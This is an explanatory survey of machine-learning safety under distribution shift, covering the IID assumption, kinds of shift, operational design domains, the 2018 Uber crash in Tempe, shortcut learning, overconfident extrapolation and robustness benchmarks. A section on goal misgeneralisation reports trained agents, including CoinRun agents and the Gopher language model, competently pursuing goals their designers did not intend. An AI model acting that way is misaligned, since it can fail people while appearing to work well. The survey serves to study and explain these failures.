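# Machine-learning safety beyond the training data: predictability, secure design and out-of-distribution detection

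## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the training data?

In machine learning, engineers make software from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. They collect the examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled with each sign's name, and run a program that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the examples well. The finished function is called a model. People now use models to read medical scans, steer cars, filter mail and answer questions. Machine-learning safety is the field that tries to keep such systems from doing harm. Much of the field deals with the fact that the examples leave out some situations, and that good results on the situations they do cover are weak evidence about the rest.

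Researchers treat the training examples as random draws from a *training distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of input and correct answer. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution, and any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the system receives in use is a *distribution shift*. Such shifts are common, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the examples of medical images from different hospitals and machines, lane boundaries in different cities, and speech in different accents.

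### Fitting a model to examples

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) uses the example of a hospital that measures patients' cholesterol to predict who will develop heart disease. The simplest model predicts disease for every patient whose cholesterol is above a threshold and health for the rest. Some people with high cholesterol stay healthy, so no threshold gets every patient right, and fitting the model means finding the threshold with the least error. To count errors, engineers choose a *loss function* L, which turns each prediction into a number. The simplest loss function gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

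Ideally the hospital would minimise the *expected risk*, the average loss over all the patients the model could meet. For a model h, an input X and a correct answer Y, this is

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

where E stands for the average under the true distribution P(X, Y). Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R(h). The hospital does have m past patients whose outcomes it knows, and it can minimise the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on them:

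R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Training means searching for the h that makes this second number small. Large neural networks are trained the same way, but they have millions of adjustable numbers, or far more, instead of one threshold.

The engineer makes the assumption when using the second number as an estimate of the first. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches the mean of the distribution that produced them. So if the m patients are independent draws from P, a fixed model's empirical risk approaches its expected risk *under P*. The engineer can use it to estimate the risk for next year's patients only if they come from P too. Statisticians call this the IID assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". The calculation doesn't check it, so the program returns the same threshold whether or not next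 year's patients resemble last year's.

The assumption buys a good deal where it holds. Suppose engineers choose among a finite number |H| of candidate models, using n examples. Kouw and Loog give the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

e(h) − ê(h) ≤ √[ (log |H| + log (2/δ)) / 2n ]

where ê(h) is the chosen model's error rate on the examples and e(h) its true error rate. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side comes to about 0.03. A model that errs on 5% of its training examples will then, with 95% confidence, err on no more than about 8% of new cases.

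For neural networks, bounds of this kind are too loose to be very useful. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, estimates that such a guarantee might take trillions of examples. Engineers therefore measure the error on a *test set*, a group of examples kept out of training. About 15,000 test examples are enough to give 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one.

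But "true error rate" here still means the error rate on the distribution that the test set came from, which is usually also the source of the training set. Neither formula has a term for any other distribution. A larger test set from the same distribution makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to others. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) concludes that the error can be arbitrarily large if the inputs in operation concentrate in a region that the training data covered poorly.

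A theory can drop the assumption only by putting another in its place. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a counterexample to the idea that no assumption is needed. If a model tells cats from dogs, and the pictures stay exactly the same while the meanings of "cat" and "dog" are swapped, every answer becomes wrong. No method could detect the swap from the pictures alone.

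With some assumption about how the old and new settings relate, weaker guarantees do survive. The bounds collected in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) have roughly this form:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the two input distributions + joint error

The joint error is the combined error of the single model that does best across both settings. Engineers can often use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance between the settings. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers in the new setting, which they usually lack. In the swapped-words case the distance is zero, but any model that is right about a picture before the swap is wrong about it afterwards, so the joint error is 1 and the bound does not rule out a model that is always wrong after the swap. Engineers can rule out such a swap only from knowledge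 of the world, in this case that the meanings of "cat" and "dog" do not change overnight.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and answers Y can be factored as P(X) × P(Y | X), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of answers given the input, or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), the distribution of answers times the distribution of inputs given the answer. Researchers name a distribution shift after the factor that changes.

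In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given cartoons of them, where the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives more everyday causes, including a camera that starts to blur, fog thicker than the designers planned for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

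In *label shift*, the proportions of the answers change, but each answer still produces the same kind of input. Flu causes the same cough in July as in January, but fewer people have flu in July, so a doctor who hears that cough in July should think flu less likely.

*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that learned the usual word in one state will use the wrong one in another. The swapped cats and dogs are the extreme case. Concept shift is hard to detect by looking for strange inputs, because the inputs may look normal.

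An input can also belong to a *new class*, one that is absent from the training data. A model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will give one of those answers when shown a rabbit. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) treats a change in the labels as the case OOD detection is meant for, and adds that deep-learning models are often overconfident on such inputs.

The terminology is not settled. Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with the arrival of a new class, while Dive into Deep Learning uses the term only for changed proportions of known classes. The narrower use is better because the known corrections depend on it. One correction for changed proportions needs no new labels. It measures how often the model confuses each class with each other class on the old data, then solves for the mix of classes that would have produced the model's predictions on the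 new data. This works only if every new case belongs to a class the model was trained on.

A correction for covariate shift has a similar limit. Engineers retrain the model, weighting each training example by its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* that the weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the risk in the new setting. But if an input had no chance of appearing in training, the divisor is zero and there is no example to weight. These methods can correct for changes in how often kinds of input appear, but not for kinds that were absent from training.

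Real cases don't fit the definitions neatly. The same textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it asked university students to donate instead. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption or any other difference between students and elderly patients. Its high score would not have shown that it could detect the disease among older men. A system can also cause the shift itself. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often and starts to lend on that basis, applicants will buy Oxfords, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

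The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers so many things that it conveys little on its own. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four types of OOD data and warn that people may mistake progress on one limited case for progress on the whole problem. At the least, anyone who calls an input OOD should say which distribution they are comparing it with.

### The operational design domain and what the model has learned

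Before machine learning, safety engineers already had their own boundary, the *operational design domain* (ODD). This is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work and its makers claim it is safe, such as particular roads and maximum levels of rainfall and wind speed. That claim does not apply outside the ODD. Even inside the ODD, a model can receive inputs unlike its training data, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate.

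The area W represents everything the system could meet in the real world. Inside it is a smaller area, C, the operational design domain (ODD), and inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned to handle. M does not fill C because the data never covers the whole domain adequately. M also has holes, which Hodge and colleagues label B, where the model fails because of its structure or training.

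Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside C because the safety claim doesn't cover it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside C, because the car may well pass one and the claim covers it, but outside M, because the model may never have learned it. A third sign has enough training images but falls in one of the holes, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model happened not to learn it.

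Two of the three signs are inside the ODD but still unfamiliar to the model. These two are worse for safety, because the car's makers have vouched for the car inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues call both signs OOD with respect to M. That stretches the term somewhat for the sign in the hole, because the training data contained it. A detector that compares new images with the training images could therefore miss that sign.

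People write C down and can check some of its limits with an instrument such as a rain gauge, but M is a by-product of the data and the training, and nobody can draw its border. Dietterich contrasts how safety engineers and machine-learning developers work. Safety engineers define the ODD, divide it into scenarios and analyse the hazards of each. Machine-learning developers have tended to gather as much data as they can, often data collected for another purpose, and this approach doesn't guarantee that M covers C well.

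For some systems, C is missing. A car that could drive anywhere, in any conditions, would have an ODD as large as the world. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no defined ODD except in narrow applications. Nobody can tell when a chatbot is operating outside its ODD if that ODD was never defined.

### Safety, reliability and security

A model can make many mistakes without harming anyone, so safety needs a definition that goes beyond error rates. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines it as the reduction or minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted event is harmful only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly chosen news story on a web portal does not count. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. (This is close to the "expected risk" above, but it measures human costs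 rather than prediction errors.) Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that arises when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because we lack knowledge that could in principle be obtained.

Varshney treats risk and uncertainty separately, though some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would make one part of the definition redundant. The separation seems right for learning systems, because minimising average loss in training reduces risk in the ordinary sense but doesn't address the chance that the examples came from the wrong distribution. It also doesn't settle what the model does in regions where the training data had few examples or none. Varshney observes that the model's output there depends wholly on the assumptions built into the type of model.

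Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare cases. If one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry and the model gets all of those images wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Varshney adds that a system in use handles a limited number of cases. A doctor who will apply a model to a handful of patients has reason to care more about its worst error than its average error.

Safety is different from reliability and security, although both words are often used in its place. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does its task, whatever the stakes. *Security* is how well it resists somebody who is trying to make it fail. A sign detector that reads 99.9% of signs is reliable, but it may still be unsafe if the signs it misses are the ones that forbid entry to a motorway exit. A car that pulls over at every doubtful sign is unreliable as transport but could be fairly safe.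 As an example of a security threat, lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2023) describe stickers designed to keep an autonomous vehicle from detecting the stop sign they are placed on. Such an attacker looks for inputs that cause failure instead of drawing them at random, so a low error rate on random test images is weak evidence of security.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for different parts of the problem. Predictability should let people judge, before they rely on a system, how likely it is to be right on a given task. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* gives the example of a doctor, who would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance. Design-time measures, which include some of the four engineering strategies that Varshney carries over to machine learning, should remove hazards and limit the damage from errors and attacks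 before the system is deployed. OOD detection should identify inputs for which the system's test results are no longer a guide, while the system is running, so that a safer response can replace acting on the model's answer.

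## Why do trained systems fail on inputs nobody anticipated?

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

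The software tracked objects with laser, radar and cameras, labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the label to predict what the object would do next. It gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal, though the software could project a path from the pedestrian's speed and direction if the label stayed the same. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. So it could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman in Tempe that label.

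| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
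| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None recorded | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in a little over 40 metres, so it had room to stop for most of the time it was tracking her. But until the last 1.5 seconds, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane.

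Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to react. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

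Machine learning was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross among the contributing factors. People had also anticipated the situation, though the software had no goal for it. Operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this.

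The car was also inside its operational design domain (ODD), since Uber allowed testing at night, on city streets and at up to 45 mph. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips didn't supply the missing goal, which engineers had to add after the crash. They also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact would have occurred and braked in time. The revised software included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

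Engineers had designed the rules about goals and earlier positions and could find and rewrite them, but nobody can correct a network's learned rule by editing a line, because it is spread over millions of numbers. At least five mechanisms can lead a network to learn bad rules, and more data from the same source helps with only one of them.

### Underspecification

Usually many different models have a low error on the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details of training then decide which of these models the engineers get, and the models may behave quite differently on other data.

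One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. It has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. In a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I are infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 3% for the short infection and about 58% for the long one. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting program.

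They then looked for the same effect in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance details of training such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies scored almost the same, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

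D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result in a medical experiment. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on those photographs than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new type of camera could not have known from the standard test which copy to choose.

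More photographs from the familiar cameras would do little to help choose between the copies, because the copies already perform almost equally well on them. The problem persisted when D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 30 copies of a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. A different kind of information can help. In the epidemic, for example, doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, which fixes the value of D.

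Later work limits how far this argument goes. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models of widely differing quality and found that those with higher accuracy on the original test usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. There were exceptions, including some kinds of artificial image corruption. The two findings are compatible because a standard test can separate a good model from a poor one without helping to choose among fifty that score the same.

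### Shortcut learning

Models trained on the same data also share errors. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* notes that they tend to rely on the same misleading correlations, so engineers can't treat several copies as independent checks on one another. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions, such as real use.

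Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one based on position, and one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the answer. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training data identifies shape as the rule the designers wanted. The type of network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

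Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for their 2018 paper, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were pneumonia cases, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, partly by using cues such as a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans.

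Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, using only their source, scored 0.861. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals, where the source could not serve as a cue.

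In the combined data, the hospital predicted pneumonia, so a model that ignored it would have done worse on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification. They cite a similar case, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects some of the doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. In the underspecified case of the stars and moons, shape and position predict the answer equally well, so a model that used shape would score just as well on the test.

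A million more X-rays from the same two sources would only have made the shortcut more reliable. X-rays from many hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia could break the link between hospital and pneumonia, but someone would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks also use fine patterns almost invisible to people, which makes shortcuts hard to find by inspection. They add that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts, because more pictures of cows on grass don't teach a network to distinguish the cow from the grass.

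Researchers have since found the same failure elsewhere. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave and colleagues, 2021) showed that systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease and did worse at new hospitals. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists shortcuts among the hazards for safety engineers and gives the example of a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

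There is also evidence that increasing a model's scale can reduce its reliance on a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reports a model that followed shape in 87% of such conflicts, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most earlier models. This is a large improvement, but researchers already knew how to measure this shortcut, so the result is much weaker evidence about shortcuts they haven't yet identified.

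### Confident extrapolation

A rule based on a sensible cue can still fail outside the range of the examples. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for a driverless train that recognises adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training data contained none. The National Academies point out that a learned component's training data serve as its specification, which is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between known examples should get an output between their labels. That assumption does not justify the outputs for inputs far beyond all the examples.

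One might hope that a model's confidence would at least fall as inputs became stranger. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a common type of network it can do the opposite, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. Their argument concerns classifiers that compute a score, called a *logit*, for each class and then convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two classes whose logits are z₁ and z₂, the confidence in class 1 is

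e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

so it depends only on the gap between the logits.

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each input produces a pattern of units that are on and off. While that pattern stays fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and each logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many patterns, and multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually stops the pattern from changing. From then on, every logit changes linearly with the factor. Unless two classes have the same slope, one logit eventually exceeds the rest by a growing margin, and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical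 weights in any region of inputs that share a pattern.

Suppose that the two logits for an input scaled by a factor a are 2a and a. The gap between them is a, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^−a). Increasing a from 1 to 5 raises this confidence from 0.73 to 0.993, even though the larger input is no better evidence for the class.

More training data can't remove the effect, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that lowers confidence on noise images, and it made networks less confident on many unfamiliar inputs. But these are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them once the input is scaled far enough.

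It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale a photograph forever, and the theorem doesn't give the confidence for any particular unusual photograph. Kang and colleagues tested more realistic inputs in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, first released in 2023. As images moved further from the training distribution, such as through stronger corruption, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess someone could make from the training data without seeing the image, which is usually a cautious one. They attribute this to weaker signals inside the network, which let its built-in constants dominate the output. An unfamiliar input may therefore produce either high or low confidence, depending on how it differs from the training data.

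### Rare cases

Some events are missing from a dataset because they are rare. If an event has probability p on each independent draw, the chance that it never appears in n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^−np when p is small.

Suppose 1% of what a car meets on the road consists of 10,000 kinds of unusual event, each with a probability of one in a million. After a million examples, about 3,700 of the kinds (a fraction of e^−1) will not have appeared. Together, these make up 0.37% of what the car will meet, or one situation in 270. A car that meets a thousand situations a day would encounter nearly four such events.

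More data of the same kind does help in this case, but how quickly it helps depends on how rare the events are. The table compares the 10,000 kinds with a million rarer kinds that together also make up 1% of all situations.

| Probability of each kind | Number of kinds | Kinds missing after 1 million examples | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | about 3,700 | fewer than 1 | 0 |
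| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | about 990,000 | about 905,000 | about 368,000 |

Ten million examples cover almost all of the first group but miss 90% of the second. Nobody knows in advance which row a real road resembles, and the road probably has events of both kinds and many in between.

The calculation overstates coverage because it counts a kind as covered after one appearance, and a network usually needs more. With a million examples, only about 37 of the 10,000 kinds in the first row would appear five times or more. For example, the training set includes the rare European traffic sign that Hodge and colleagues describe, but the model may never learn it. According to the National Academies, learning methods also reach a low overall error by performing worse on rare inputs in order to perform better on frequent ones.

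As with the overturned lorries, such failures barely lower a model's average accuracy, and they happen on the same cases every time. In another example from *Planning for Mistakes*, an obstacle detector on a train consistently misses people in wheelchairs. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data may contain too few wheelchairs to reveal the problem.

The formula also assumes that examples are drawn independently and that the world doesn't change. Fifty thousand trips around the same 11-mile loop are much less varied than trips on fifty thousand different roads. Hodge and colleagues add that some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record. Engineers often simulate them instead, but the simulations differ from reality. Some events had a probability of zero when the data was collected. The National Academies call settings such as public roads *open worlds*, where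 new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing even inside the ODD. Someone therefore has to keep collecting examples and retraining the system after it enters service.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A system that takes actions can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers often train such systems by *reinforcement learning*, which gives the agent a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjusts it to collect more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded.

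Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward had not favoured the goal the designers intended.

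In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. There were more chests than keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided many more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Adding more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not make the two goals easier to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. This was easy to fix because they already knew which two goals the original levels failed to distinguish. Designers of a more complicated agent would have to guess which of its successes in training had more than one possible explanation.

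Shah and colleagues extended the finding to language models later in 2022, in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. They gave Gopher, a large language model, a few examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an arithmetic expression containing them. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. Because they taught Gopher through examples in its prompt and did not retrain it, the result is a looser parallel to CoinRun than one from a second game would be.

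The word "goal" may imply more than these experiments establish. Nobody looked inside the CoinRun agent and found a desire to go right, and a learned habit of moving right would explain its behaviour equally well. The practical risk is the same either way. An agent that cannot cope with a new setting usually performs visibly badly. The CoinRun agent played well to the end of the level, so only someone watching the coin would have noticed the failure.

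## How large are the losses, and have general-purpose models removed them?

To measure how much accuracy trained systems lose on new inputs, researchers have tested them on data from a new source. Much of the early work used image classifiers.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The mildest version of the experiment tries to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They took new pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for choosing correctly labelled ones. This produced 10,000 new test photographs.

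Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. Chance could not explain so large a drop on 10,000 images. Another suspect was overfitting to the test, since researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same old photographs. But the scores of the different models fell close to a straight line:

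new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is greater than 1, so better models lost slightly less. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most.

The remaining possible explanation was the photographs themselves. For each candidate picture, Recht and colleagues had recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the pictures with the most agreement, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original test's level of agreement. Both sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from both.

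*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was also flawed. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so luck affected the result. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and matching those that happen to land heads every time with coins that always land heads. The two groups have the same record but will behave differently on the next flip. Similarly, some of the new photographs had only seemed as easy as the old ones. With 40 workers per picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

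The correction explains most of the loss but does not reduce it, because the models still got the new photographs wrong. A careful team followed a documented procedure but unknowingly produced a noticeably different distribution.

### Shifts in real use

The differences are larger when a system moves to a new hospital or country. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which each example is labelled with its source, so that researchers can train on some sources and test on others. The table gives six of its results for ordinary training.

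| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Location | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
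| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the animals, where the score combines missed and mistaken identifications and averages them over species.

Part of such a gap may arise because the new setting is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and any model would struggle to separate the heads there. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model partly on data from the new setting and tested both models there. The second model did much better, so the task was learnable and the shift had caused the loss. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals, so some of that gap could come from harder slides.

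Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift. One of them, Group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group in the training data instead of the average loss. It raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average. On the other nine datasets, the three methods mostly failed to help and sometimes made performance much worse. On a cell-image task, another of the methods, IRM, cut accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%.

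Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops, so these figures do not estimate a typical loss. They left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop, including a change of location for a system that recognises objects on the road. They also found that repeated training runs varied only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points. That is milder than the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues reported, perhaps because WILDS training sets combine many sources.

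### What broad training changed

Later models learned from far more varied data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the names of the possible classes and picks the closest, so it needs no examples from ImageNet.

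Researchers judge general-purpose models by their *effective robustness*, which is how far their accuracy on shifted data exceeds what their ordinary accuracy would predict. Under the linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found, a model with 80% accuracy on the old photographs should get about 68.6% on the new ones. If it got 75%, its effective robustness would be 6.4 percentage points. CLIP had high effective robustness on seven natural shifts, including sketches and video frames, and reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

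CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness when it was adapted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to the model's internal features using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly. A company that adapts a general model to its own data could lose robustness in the same way, but it would see only an improvement on its own test set.

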